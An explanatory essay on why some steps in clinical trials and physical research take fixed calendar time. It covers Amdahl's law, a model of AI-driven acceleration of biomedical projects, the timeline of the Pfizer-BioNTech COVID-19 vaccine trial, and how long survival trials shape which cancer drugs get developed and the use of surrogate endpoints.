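# Fixed waiting times in clinical trials, field tests and physical R&amp;D

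## Why some research steps take a fixed amount of time

Many steps in research and production take a set amount of calendar time. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prolongs life has to follow patients until enough time has passed to measure survival. A plant breeder has to wait for seed before growing the next generation, and an engineer who wants to promise that a new solar panel will last 25 years cannot inspect one that has already been in use that long. More money and staff speed up much of the work around these steps, but the steps themselves still take about as long.

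A research step that takes a fixed amount of time is a serial-time bottleneck, meaning that it must finish before the next step can begin and that more thinking does not shorten it. AI has made these steps more interesting, because if machines take over the thinking in research, its overall speed will depend on how much of the calendar time had been spent thinking.

### Latency, throughput and the critical path

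A home baker kneads dough for 15 minutes, lets it rise for two hours, and bakes the loaf for 45 minutes. The loaf's latency, meaning the calendar time from start to result, is three hours. Throughput is the number of loaves finished per unit of time. Ten bakers working in parallel finish ten loaves in the same three hours, so parallelization raises throughput tenfold without changing latency.

If the baker also makes a soup that takes 50 minutes, dinner is still three hours away, because the soup can be made while the dough rises. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, runs through the bread. A quicker soup recipe would not make dinner any earlier, and even instant kneading would save only 15 minutes. A warmer kitchen would help more, since dough rises faster in the warm (up to the point where heat kills the yeast). The rise is therefore "fixed" only in the sense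 that extra effort does not shorten it, though a change in the process sometimes does.

The best-known example of a task that extra people cannot shorten comes from the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. He thought many software tasks were similar, because debugging is sequential.

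Computer hardware shows the same split between throughput and latency over a longer period. Patterson (2004), in *Latency Lags Bandwith*, compared 20 to 25 years of progress in processors, memory, networks and disks, and found that throughput, which hardware engineers call bandwidth, had improved more than latency in all four. In processors and networks, bandwidth had improved 1,000 to 2,000 times and latency only 20 to 40 times. This is partly because buyers can always increase bandwidth by adding units, which doesn't make any single operation faster. It is also partly because physics limits latency, since no signal can reach a computer 300 metres away in less than a microsecond. Patterson also noted that buffers raise bandwidth but increase latency. A laboratory makes the same trade when it holds samples until it has a full batch, which keeps the instrument from sitting idle but makes every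 sample wait.

### Five sources of duration

Steps that look equally slow on a schedule can be slow for quite different reasons, and the reason decides what would shorten them.

Some effects need time to appear. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, asked eight biomedical researchers what would hold their projects back, and one named the time-frame of the experiment, "looking at 3 month effect after intervention". A study of what happens after three months takes at least three months, and enrolling more people does not shorten it. Researchers can look for an early sign that predicts the later outcome, or apply harsher conditions so that the effect comes sooner. Both methods assume that the faster result predicts what would happen over the full period, and someone must already have tested that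 assumption, usually by waiting the full period.

Living things also take time to reproduce. Cells have a maximum growth rate under given conditions, animals need time to gestate, and crops need time to set seed. Each generation must also follow the one before, so a programme that needs six generations takes six times as long as a single generation. A breeder can try to shorten the generations or manage with fewer of them.

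Other studies wait for enough events or exposure to accumulate. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections for a statistically meaningful result, and one participant in a hundred catches the disease each year. With 10,000 participants, there are 100 infections a year and the trial takes 18 months. With 30,000, it takes six. Parallelization directly shortens only this kind of waiting, and it is limited in practice by how many people the organisers can recruit and how common the disease is. Another of the eight researchers said that taking blood samples from 200 people was a crucial limit and that it "simply takes a definite time". This limit seems less fundamental, because a single blood draw takes minutes and more clinics could finish 200 of them sooner, unless ethical constraints or the participants' schedules prevent it.

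Research takes longer when each test depends on the result of the last. An engineer looking for one faulty part among a thousand can test half of them, then half of the suspect half, and so on, which takes about ten rounds, or ten weeks at a week per round. Testing all thousand parts at once would take one week but cost far more. This works only when the engineer can list the candidates beforehand. Often the last result suggests the next design, and then the total time is the number of rounds multiplied by the time each round takes. Better thinking helps by reducing the number of rounds. A third survey respondent recalled a project that spent 12 months on experiments trying "to optimize the wrong thing". Choosing the right target would have saved that time without making any experiment faster, although the respondent was unsure whether an AI with human-level judgement would have chosen better.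 Teams can also guess the last result, start the next step before it is in, and discard the work if the guess is wrong, as modern processors do with their instructions.

Finally, researchers wait on queues, contracts and rules. In studies collected in the peer-reviewed version of the Hebenstreit paper (2026), ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, and a preprint takes 199 days to become a published article. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, while reviewers spend around six hours on a paper in each round. Six hours is about 0.2% of 17 weeks, and the paper spends almost all the remaining time waiting in someone's inbox.

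This last kind of delay should be kept apart from the other four because people impose it and can remove it. It is easy to confuse with a natural delay because a rule often copies one. If a regulator asks for two years of follow-up, the reason may be that the side effects take that long to show. A reasonable check is to ask whether a careful researcher would still have to wait for the answer without the rule.

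### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s, computer designers worked out how to calculate what a project gains when only some of its parts speed up. Amdahl (1967), a computer architect at IBM, argued against machines built from many processors because about 40% of the instructions in real programs were housekeeping, which moved data around and seemed to be sequential by nature. A dedicated design might halve that share but very probably would not cut it to a third. If housekeeping fell to 20% of the original load and everything else took no time, the machine would be five times as fast. Amdahl put the ceiling at five to seven times, however many processors the designer added.

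His paper contains no equations. The usual formula is in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Here s is the share of the original time that stays sequential, and N is the factor by which the rest gets faster. As N grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/s. Even a small sequential share limits the speed-up considerably. With 1,024 processors, the speed-up is 91 if the sequential share is 1% and 24 if it is 4%.

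Gustafson objected to Amdahl's formula. At Sandia National Laboratories, his group had run three physics programs with sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8% on a 1,024-processor machine. The formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021 because they had increased the size of the problem with the number of processors. Gustafson argued that people use extra processors to run much finer calculations in the time they were already willing to wait. He was right about how people use computers, but Amdahl's limit on the speed-up of a fixed calculation still holds, because Gustafson's gain is in throughput, the amount of work done in a given time. Similarly, a hospital network with ten times the capacity can run ten times as many trials, but a patient waiting for the result of one particular trial waits just as long.

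### A 36-month project

Hebenstreit and colleagues, most of them at the Medical University of Vienna, applied the same reasoning to biomedical research. They wanted to know how far general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as language models that handle many kinds of task, could speed up projects that researchers run in the present way. Their formula is Amdahl's law in months:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

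Non-compressible time is the part of a research project that takes just as long however fast the other steps become. MedUni Vienna's *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* (2026), the university's own summary, gives cell division, the development of organisms and the progression of disease as examples.

The worked example is an imaginary three-year project, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of cognitive work (reading, designing, analysing, writing) and 12 months of laboratory work, including three spent waiting on biological processes. In the most advanced scenario, AI makes cognitive work 100 times faster and robots make physical work 25 times faster. The cognitive work then takes 0.24 months and the other nine laboratory months shrink to 0.36, but the biological waiting still takes three months. The whole project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup, and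 the share of it spent on biological waiting rises from 8.3% to 83%.

The duration in months under each combination of speeds is as follows.

| | Physical work unaided | Physical work 2× faster | Physical work 25× faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive work unaided | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2× faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100× faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Even if every compressible step were instantaneous, the project would still take three months, a twelvefold speedup. So once the speedup factors reach 100 and 25, better AI or robots would save little more time, and the project's length would depend almost entirely on the three months of fixed time. Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed three months for illustration, and they say that work on whole animals or people would include more fixed time. If all 12 laboratory months were waiting, the project would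 take 12.2 months even with cognitive work 100 times faster, a threefold speedup.

Hebenstreit and colleagues divide research into nine tasks and also assume that only one of them, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They therefore count ethics approval and publication as cognitive work and apply the hundredfold speed-up to both, which shortens a 17-week peer review to a little over a day. Machines could perhaps review that fast, but journals and committees would have to let them.

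The survey answers in the preprint allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The eight researchers described real projects that had ended in high-impact journals. The average project lasted 72 months, of which about 20 went to experiments, 14 to publication and two to ethics approval and permits. Speed up the experiments 25-fold and the rest of the work a hundredfold, leave publication and permits as they are, and the average project still takes about 17 months. That is a gain of a little over four times, with no biological waiting in the sum at all. (It overstates the queues somewhat, because part of the publication time is real revision work.)

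### Where the acceleration factors come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues based the factors of 100 and 25 on a review of literature from the five years to March 2025. They found 20 measured or estimated speed-ups in 16 publications, eight for cognitive tasks and 12 for physical ones. Where a study gave a range, they used its mean. The values fell into two clusters. Many were below 3×, and most of the others were above 10× for physical tasks and above 50× for cognitive tasks. The researchers used 2× for current systems and chose 100 and 25, which they considered cautious, from the upper cluster.

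On the cognitive side, the upper cluster consists of only three systems. One wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, against the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. Another analysed gene-activity data in five minutes, against 10 to 12 hours at two service facilities, and the third completed computational research cycles in about eight hours, against 7 to 14 weeks. All three worked entirely on computers. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in the review, so 100× may well be too low now, but in the 36-month example even an infinite speedup of the cognitive work would save only one more week.

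The physical factors deserve more suspicion. Half of the 12 are projections, a company's internal figures or an anecdote. Three of the 12 come from one protein-engineering study. Its actual project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months by ordinary methods, so the speed-up was 1–2×. The other two values are estimates: the researchers thought they could reach 3–6× with better planning and 15–50× with continuous operation.

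Of the eight researchers surveyed, all seven who rated experiment design thought 100× was an overestimate. Seven of eight thought 100× was also too high for hypothesis generation, and seven of eight thought 25× was too high for carrying out experiments. They were more willing to believe in large gains for paperwork. Four of seven found the factor for ethics approval plausible, and two more thought it was too low. Three called biological and physical time limits a crucial limit, one called them insignificant, and the others gave ratings in between. The only limit that every respondent rated as at least moderate was how quickly the scientific community can absorb new tools. Eight people are too few to settle anything, and one of them said of their own estimates that they "expect to be wrong about most of them".

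Hebenstreit and colleagues point out that robotic systems owe their gains mainly to working in parallel and without breaks, so the physical speed-up factors don't necessarily show that individual experiments run faster. In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues describe a laboratory robot that carried out 688 experiments in eight days. Each would have taken about half a day by hand, or 344 working days in total, so the review credits the robot with a 40-fold speed-up. But the robot handled 16 samples at a time. If its batches were full and ran one after another, it completed 43 batches at about four and a half hours each, which is no quicker than the half working day, or about four hours, needed for one experiment by hand. The whole gain then came from processing 16 samples in parallel and working through the night.

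That still saved this project a real amount of time, because it consisted of a great many short tests. The same robot would barely shorten a project consisting of one two-year test. Higher throughput shortens a project only when its length comes from the number of tests rather than from a single test on the critical path. A few entries in the review describe true reductions in latency. One automated platform changed the process for fusing a powder into a solid, which cut the heating step from between two and six hours to ten minutes.

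A speed-up measured in one laboratory is therefore little help in predicting the speed-up in another field until someone has worked out what causes the waiting there. Vaccines, cancer drugs, wheat, batteries, self-driving cars, reactors and chip factories all have a reputation for being slow, and each has to be examined to find which of the five sources sets its duration.

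## COVID-19 vaccines: how years of testing became eleven months

Most vaccines take years to develop. A company first tests a candidate in cells and animals, then in fewer than a hundred volunteers (phase 1), then in up to several hundred (phase 2) and finally in thousands (phase 3). Pfizer and BioNTech took a COVID-19 vaccine through all these steps in 2020, and the United States authorized it eleven months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. It reached the US public faster than any previous vaccine, according to Roll Call's *FDA authorizes first COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). Companies and governments had removed most of the delays that people impose, so the eleven months give a fair idea of how much waiting the testing itself required.

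### From sequence to authorization

The virus's genetic sequence was published on 10 January 2020. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike the virus uses to enter cells. BioNTech could therefore design the vaccine from the published sequence, without growing the virus. The later dates come from the trial review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2020), which regulates medicines.

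| Dates in 2020 | Main activity | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January to 29 April | Design, laboratory and animal tests | 110 |
| 29 April to 27 July | Small trials to choose a candidate and dose | 89 |
| 27 July to 14 November | Large trial, up to the final data cut-off | 110 |
| 14 to 20 November | Preparing the application | 6 |
| 20 November to 11 December | FDA review | 21 |

The FDA's review included a public hearing at which outside advisers voted 17–4 in favour, as Mezher reported in *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use* (2020). Britain authorized the vaccine on 2 December based on the same trial, so about nine of the 336 days were due to differences in procedure.

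Moderna, a US company with a similar vaccine, started its phase 1 trial on 16 March, six weeks before Pfizer's US trial. But both companies began their large trials on 27 July, and Moderna's dosing schedule then put it slightly behind. Its two doses were 28 days apart and it counted infections only from 14 days after the second, so an infection could not count toward the result until six weeks after the first dose, compared with four weeks in Pfizer's trial. Moderna enrolled 30,420 people and found 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 94.1%, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. The FDA authorized its vaccine on 18 December.

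### Overlapping steps, and who paid for them

A vaccine company normally finishes one trial and studies the results for months before paying for the next. Two companies told the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, that this is partly to limit financial risk. The GAO's report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) covers the government programme that supported six COVID-19 vaccines. One company would normally have spent six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but in 2020 it took three weeks. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before its phase 1 trial was over. Pfizer and BioNTech amended the plan of their phase 1/2 study and expanded it instead of setting up a new trial, according to their *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* (2020).

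At least half of the companies also began human trials before finishing some of their animal studies, either running the two at the same time or relying on results from earlier vaccines of the same type. But all six still gathered safety and antibody data from a small group before they enrolled thousands, which suggests that large trials really do need those data first.

Manufacturing overlapped with testing too. By 1 July, almost four weeks before the large trial began, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) were preparing to make doses "at risk", meaning they would have to throw them away if the vaccine failed. On 6 October, the European Medicines Agency also began a rolling review of the vaccine, in which officials read each batch of data as it arrives, so that little besides the trial result remains to be checked at the end.

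Governments and companies shared the financial risk. By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Moderna received nearly $1 billion of public money for development. Pfizer took no US development money, though the German government supported its partner BioNTech. Pfizer would therefore have borne much of the cost of a failed trial, but it had a $1.95 billion US order if the vaccine was authorized. The US government reduced its own risk by backing six vaccines that used three technologies. One of the six, from Sanofi and GSK, had not entered phase 3 by the end of January 2021.

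Even with this head start, doses were scarce at first. By 31 January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses they were due to supply by the end of March. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had usually arrived within a week.

The eleven months also leave out a lot of earlier research. Scientists had been working on synthetic mRNA for decades, and the first human trials of an mRNA flu vaccine packed in fat particles took place in 2015, according to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*. Work on MERS, a related coronavirus, had shown how to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Both companies did this with the same two small changes to the protein, as *mRNA vaccines in the prevention and treatment of diseases* describes. A vaccine for a new virus from a less familiar family would probably have taken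 longer.

### Waiting for infections

The large trial was event-driven, so it ended after a set number of COVID-19 cases and not on a set date. Statisticians choose that number in advance from the smallest effect they want to detect. Pfizer and BioNTech planned a final analysis at 164 cases, with earlier looks at 62, 92 and 120. The wait is roughly:

waiting time = events needed / (participants × infection rate)

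About 34,900 people counted towards the main result. They had 170 cases in 4,436 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), a rate of 3.8% a year. The waiting time is therefore 164 / (34,900 × 0.038) = 0.12 years, or about 45 days. This has to match the actual wait because the rate comes from the trial itself, so the formula is more useful for working out how the wait would have changed under other conditions.

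Doubling the number of participants would have cut the 45 days to 22. This would have saved about three weeks of a 110-day trial, but only if the organisers could have recruited the extra people just as quickly. In September the companies raised their target from 30,000 to 44,000, but people who joined late added little. Someone who received a first dose in mid-October could not count as a case until mid-November, when the trial was already reaching its final analysis.

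If infections had been ten times rarer, the 45 days would have become about 450, and the final analysis would have come around December 2021, a year after the authorization. To compensate, the companies would have needed ten times as many participants. This is why Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) looked for trial sites in areas where they expected the virus to spread. Cases also accumulated faster as infections surged and more participants passed their second dose, rising from 94 on 4 November to 170 ten days later.

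An effective vaccine also lengthens the wait, because fewer people in the vaccine group fall ill. The 3.8% is the average of annual rates of 7.3% in the placebo group and 0.4% in the vaccine group. If the vaccine had had no effect, both groups would have fallen ill at the higher rate, and the 164 cases would have accumulated in about 23 days.

### What stayed fixed

Enrolling more participants could not shorten the three weeks between doses or the time the immune system needs to respond. In the first two weeks after the first dose, vaccinated people caught COVID-19 about as often as people on placebo, and less often after that. Testing a single dose, as Johnson & Johnson did, removes the gap between doses but not the wait for the immune response.

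The FDA set the third fixed period. In October 2020 it asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the vaccine recipients had been followed that long. Krause and Gruber (2020), both FDA vaccine officials, explained why in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects that plausibly come from a vaccine generally start within six weeks, and doctors need some time to notice and assess them. Early antibodies peak within two to four weeks, so if protection depended on them alone, it might visibly weaken in the second month.

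A careful researcher who wanted to catch those side effects would have waited about six weeks even without the rule. How much longer to wait is a judgement about how much certainty to require in an emergency. The World Health Organization (WHO) had proposed three months, the FDA generally asks for six before it fully licenses a vaccine, and trials of the shingles vaccine Shingrix followed people for a median of more than three years.

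The rule was politically awkward, because it probably ruled out a vaccine before the US presidential election, as CBS News reported in *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*. But it cost less time than the argument over it might suggest. On 4 November, when the trial had 94 cases, the participants in that analysis had a median follow-up of slightly less than two months. Ten days later they had more. Without the rule, the companies could have applied perhaps two weeks sooner, or somewhat more if they had used their first planned look at 62 cases. (Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is among those who think approval could have come sooner.)

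The three weeks between doses and the two months of follow-up together took about 82 of the large trial's 110 days. Most of the remaining four weeks went on enrolling the first half of the participants. The trial could not have been much shorter under these rules, even if every infection had happened at once.

### What two months could not show

The FDA wrote in December 2020 that nobody could yet assess protection beyond two months, which could be learned only by waiting. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, efficacy later fell from 96% in the first two months to 84% between the fourth and sixth months. Moderna's vaccine still had an efficacy of 93.2% after a median of 5.3 months, according to *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*, but new variants then made updated vaccines necessary.

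Early authorization also made the question harder to answer. The companies had planned to follow participants for about two years, but they offered the vaccines to the placebo groups once they were available. That ended the long-term comparison (*SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*). Researchers then had to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people outside the trials, and those groups differ in many other ways.

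Finding rare side effects mostly takes more people, not more time. If none of the roughly 21,700 people in a vaccine group has a certain reaction, statisticians can be 95% sure only that it affects fewer than about one person in 7,000. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, occurred about 11 times per million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. At that rate, the trial would have produced less than half a case on average. Over 70% of the cases came within 15 minutes of the injection, so years of extra follow-up in the same trial would not have helped.

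Much the same is true of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that usually appears within days. In 2021 US health authorities counted about 40 reports per million second doses of mRNA vaccine in males aged 12 to 29. The trial's main safety analysis included 7,385 vaccinated men between 18 and 64. Even if all of them had faced the same risk as the 12 to 29 age group, the expected number of cases would have been 0.3. Doctors reported the first severe allergic reactions as soon as public vaccination began, but myocarditis was detected only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

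### Infecting volunteers deliberately

A human challenge trial removes the wait for infections. Researchers vaccinate some volunteers, give the others a placebo and then expose all of them to the virus. If half of the placebo group becomes infected within days, researchers can find out whether the vaccine works with about a hundred volunteers instead of tens of thousands. Supporters, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, argued in spring 2020 that young, healthy people faced a low risk of death and could consent to it, much as kidney donors do. Getting a vaccine even a month sooner could save many lives.

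Critics objected that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. They also questioned how much time the method would save. A result in healthy 25-year-olds does not show that a vaccine protects 80-year-olds, who needed it most. A hundred volunteers are also too few to test safety, so a regulator would still have wanted thousands of people and the two months of follow-up.

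The doubts about time were justified for COVID-19. The UK government's vaccine taskforce commissioned a challenge programme in 2020, but the first volunteers entered the study on 6 March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating the public. According to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, researchers put a small dose of the virus into the noses of 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 30, quarantined them for at least 14 days and followed them for a year. The researchers wanted to find a dose that infected people safely and to observe the infection from its first hours, and they did not test a vaccine. Of the 34 volunteers in the main analysis, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill.

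A challenge trial has its own critical path. Researchers have to produce the virus to medical standards, obtain ethics approval, prepare isolation rooms and find the right dose before they can test any vaccine. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, found that people who already had antibodies were hard to infect, even with much higher doses. By then a useful trial needed a newer strain, which meant more preparation.

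The ethical dispute has continued. Infected volunteers in the first study scored slightly lower on cognitive tests for up to a year, although none had noticed a problem. Chiu and Hampshire (2025) replied to critics in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’* that the team had followed the WHO's ethical framework and consulted the public beforehand. The case for challenge trials looks stronger when a disease is too rare for an ordinary trial, especially if the strain and dose are ready in advance. In 2020, COVID-19 was common enough for ordinary trials, and the strain and dose were not ready.

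### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, was fast because its design was simple and it enrolled patients in large numbers. Its main endpoint was death within 28 days, so the organisers had to follow each survivor for four weeks, but they saved time on almost everything else. The first patient joined in March 2020, nine days after the team drafted the protocol. Doctors at 176 hospitals filled in a short online form, a computer assigned the treatment, and much of the follow-up came from records the health service already kept. The trial tested several drugs at the same time against the same control group.

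On 16 June, 14 weeks after the draft protocol, the organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Of the 2,104 patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%.

The waiting-time formula explains much of this speed. About a quarter of the patients died within four weeks, so 6,425 patients produced almost 1,600 events, while the vaccine trial had 170 events among nearly 35,000 people. RECOVERY also needed its large enrolment, because a hundred patients at a single hospital would have been too few to distinguish a difference of three percentage points from chance. The drug was decades old and needed no new factory or early safety trials. British hospitals already had it in stock and could start prescribing it for COVID-19 on the day of the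 announcement.

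## Cancer and Alzheimer's trials: waiting years for an outcome

RECOVERY needed to follow each patient for only 28 days because severe COVID-19 runs its course within weeks. Most cancers take far longer. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, a group with a five-year survival rate of about 20%. It followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The other enrolled men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate, a group with a five-year survival rate of about 80%. It followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. Both treatments prolonged life, but the second trial took six times as long because its patients were healthier.

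### How many deaths a trial needs

A survival trial compares how fast people die in two groups. Its precision depends mainly on the number of deaths, since patients who are still alive at the end add little information about the difference. In the early 1980s the statistician David Schoenfeld worked out how many deaths a trial needs. For two groups of equal size, the formula is:

d = 4(z_a + z_b)² / (ln HR)²

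HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate in the treated group divided by the death rate in the control group. A ratio of 0.75 means that treated patients die at a rate 25% lower than control patients. The organisers take the two z values from the normal distribution, according to the error rates they will accept. Setting z_a to 1.96 keeps the risk of declaring a difference when there is none at 5% (two-sided). Setting z_b to 1.28 gives the trial 90% power, a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. With these values, the top of the fraction is about 42.

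The number of deaths needed then depends only on the strength of the drug, and the wait depends on how quickly those deaths occur. The table gives the wait for each of the two kinds of prostate cancer in a trial of 1,000 patients, assuming everyone joins on the same day, death rates stay constant and the drug works at once.

| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Wait if 20% survive five years | Wait if 80% survive five years |
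| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 508 | 2.5 years | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 88 | under 5 months | 2.8 years |

(The waits in the top row are close to those of the real trials, which is partly luck, because the real trials differed from this one in size and effect.)

To show a benefit, a trial of a drug that halves the death rate needs about a sixth as many deaths as a trial of one that cuts it by a quarter, so a better drug can be tested sooner. The organisers rarely know beforehand how effective a drug is, but they can plan early looks at the data and stop if the benefit is already clear. Enrolling 5,000 men instead of 1,000 would also cut the 18-year wait to under three years, if the organisers could find that many and if the benefit appeared that early. In a slow disease the benefit may take longer to appear, because a treatment that stops a tumour from spreading prevents deaths that would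 have come years later.

A trial of a preventive drug can take decades even if the drug works perfectly. Budish and colleagues imagine a vaccine that men receive at 20 to prevent prostate cancer. If the vaccine always worked, six cases, all in the placebo group, would be enough for a statistically significant result. But the organisers would still wait about 30 years for them, because hardly any men get the disease before their fifties. A highly effective drug also doesn't make late side effects appear earlier, and its trial may even reveal fewer of them because it ends sooner.

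### The research that companies avoid

Long trials also influence which drugs companies develop. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before human trials begin. A company that takes three years to get from filing to sale has 17 years without competition, while one that takes 18 years has two.

Budish and colleagues built a model of this incentive. In its simplest form, where the company is no more impatient than society and competitors copy the drug as soon as the patent ends, the share of a drug's useful life that falls under patent is:

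share = 1 − δ^(20 − t)

Here t is the number of years from invention to sale. A year of use is worth δ times as much for each year it is delayed, because of discounting and the risk that something better replaces the drug. If δ is 0.95, the share is 58% for a three-year delay and 10% for an 18-year delay. Society also prefers to have drugs sooner, so some preference for short trials is reasonable, but as the delay grows, the company's incentive falls faster than the drug's value to society. Impatient managers or investors would widen the gap. A 1984 US law restores half a year of patent to some companies for each year in trials, up to five years, which would extend the two years to seven at most.

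To test the model, Budish and colleagues needed to know how long a drug would take to reach the market, including drugs that nobody had developed. They used patients' five-year survival rate as a stand-in, because trials generally take longer when patients live longer. They divided cancers by organ and stage into 201 groups, such as localised breast cancer, and matched US patient records to a National Cancer Institute registry of trials from 1973 to 2011. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern held after adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost to each cancer. The registry held 17,679 trials for cancers that had come back after treatment and 523 for preventing cancer.

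Public funders also ran fewer trials where survival was longer, but their number fell by only 8.6% for each ten points, compared with about 13% for private companies. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years. The registry does not name the sponsor of about half the trials, which weakens the comparison. Public funders may also choose long trials because companies avoid them, so their choices don't directly measure what would be best for society.

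Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers are simply harder to treat with drugs by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas, where doctors can count cancerous cells in blood or bone marrow and regulators have long accepted those counts in place of survival. In their data, 92% of approved drugs for blood cancers had relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% of approved drugs for other cancers. Among blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials in that group too.

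Survival followed the same pattern. Between 1973 and 2003, it improved for blood cancers at every starting survival rate, while progress in other cancers was mostly in the deadliest ones. If those other cancers had improved as much as blood cancers with the same starting survival rate, their five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. Budish and colleagues estimate that this would have added about 1.07 years of life per patient, or 890,000 years in total for patients diagnosed in the United States in 2003. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

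The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The estimate assumes that the slower blood cancers are representative of other slow cancers, and a few lucky discoveries in leukaemia or lymphoma would look the same in the data as an effect of shorter trials. The 890,000 years also include every gain that shorter trials might have brought, such as earlier results, and not just the avoided harm from companies choosing the wrong projects.

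US regulators had approved only six products to prevent cancer, and each had either used a surrogate endpoint or relied mainly on publicly funded trials. One possible remedy is to start a drug's patent term when it goes on sale, but *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) notes a concern that stronger patents can hold back later research. Another is to subsidize long trials. Of these three approaches, only surrogate endpoints make trials shorter.

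### Approval on an early sign

In cancer trials, the usual surrogates are whether tumours shrink and how long they take to start growing again. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a follow-up trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails or never takes place. Companies were often slow to start these trials, so a 2022 law lets the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval.

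The results of those follow-up trials have been mixed. *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) looked at 93 cancer drug uses granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2017. Follow-up trials had found longer survival for 19 of them. Many of the other trials had measured a surrogate again, sometimes the same one. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals that were more than five years old. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval and ten had been withdrawn, but only 20 of the 46 had shown longer survival or better quality of life. A missing survival benefit does not prove that a drug is useless, since patients in the control group often switch to it when their disease gets worse. But years later, doctors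 were still unsure what patients had gained from early approval.

Early evidence of a drug's benefit can weaken in later trials, as it did for Avastin in breast cancer. In 2008 the FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for this use because it had delayed tumour growth by more than five months in one trial. Later trials found delays of about one to three months and no improvement in survival, and the agency revoked the approval for breast cancer in 2011. In the meantime, patients had risked side effects including severe bleeding.

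A drug can also improve the surrogate and kill patients. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed those heartbeats, and doctors prescribed them expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. Patients first took a drug to check that it suppressed their extra beats, and only those in whom it did entered the main comparison. The trial then assigned 755 of them to stay on encainide or flecainide and 743 to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 people (8.3%) had died in the drug group and 26 (3.5%) in the placebo group.

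The extra heartbeats were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs also caused dangerous rhythms. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming raised a similar objection to using PSA, a protein in the blood that rises with the extent of prostate cancer, as a surrogate. PSA does not make the cancer progress, so a drug might lower it without prolonging life. A surrogate can safely replace the outcome only if it captures the drug's whole effect on that outcome, including harm the drug does by another route. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome in untreated patients cannot establish this.

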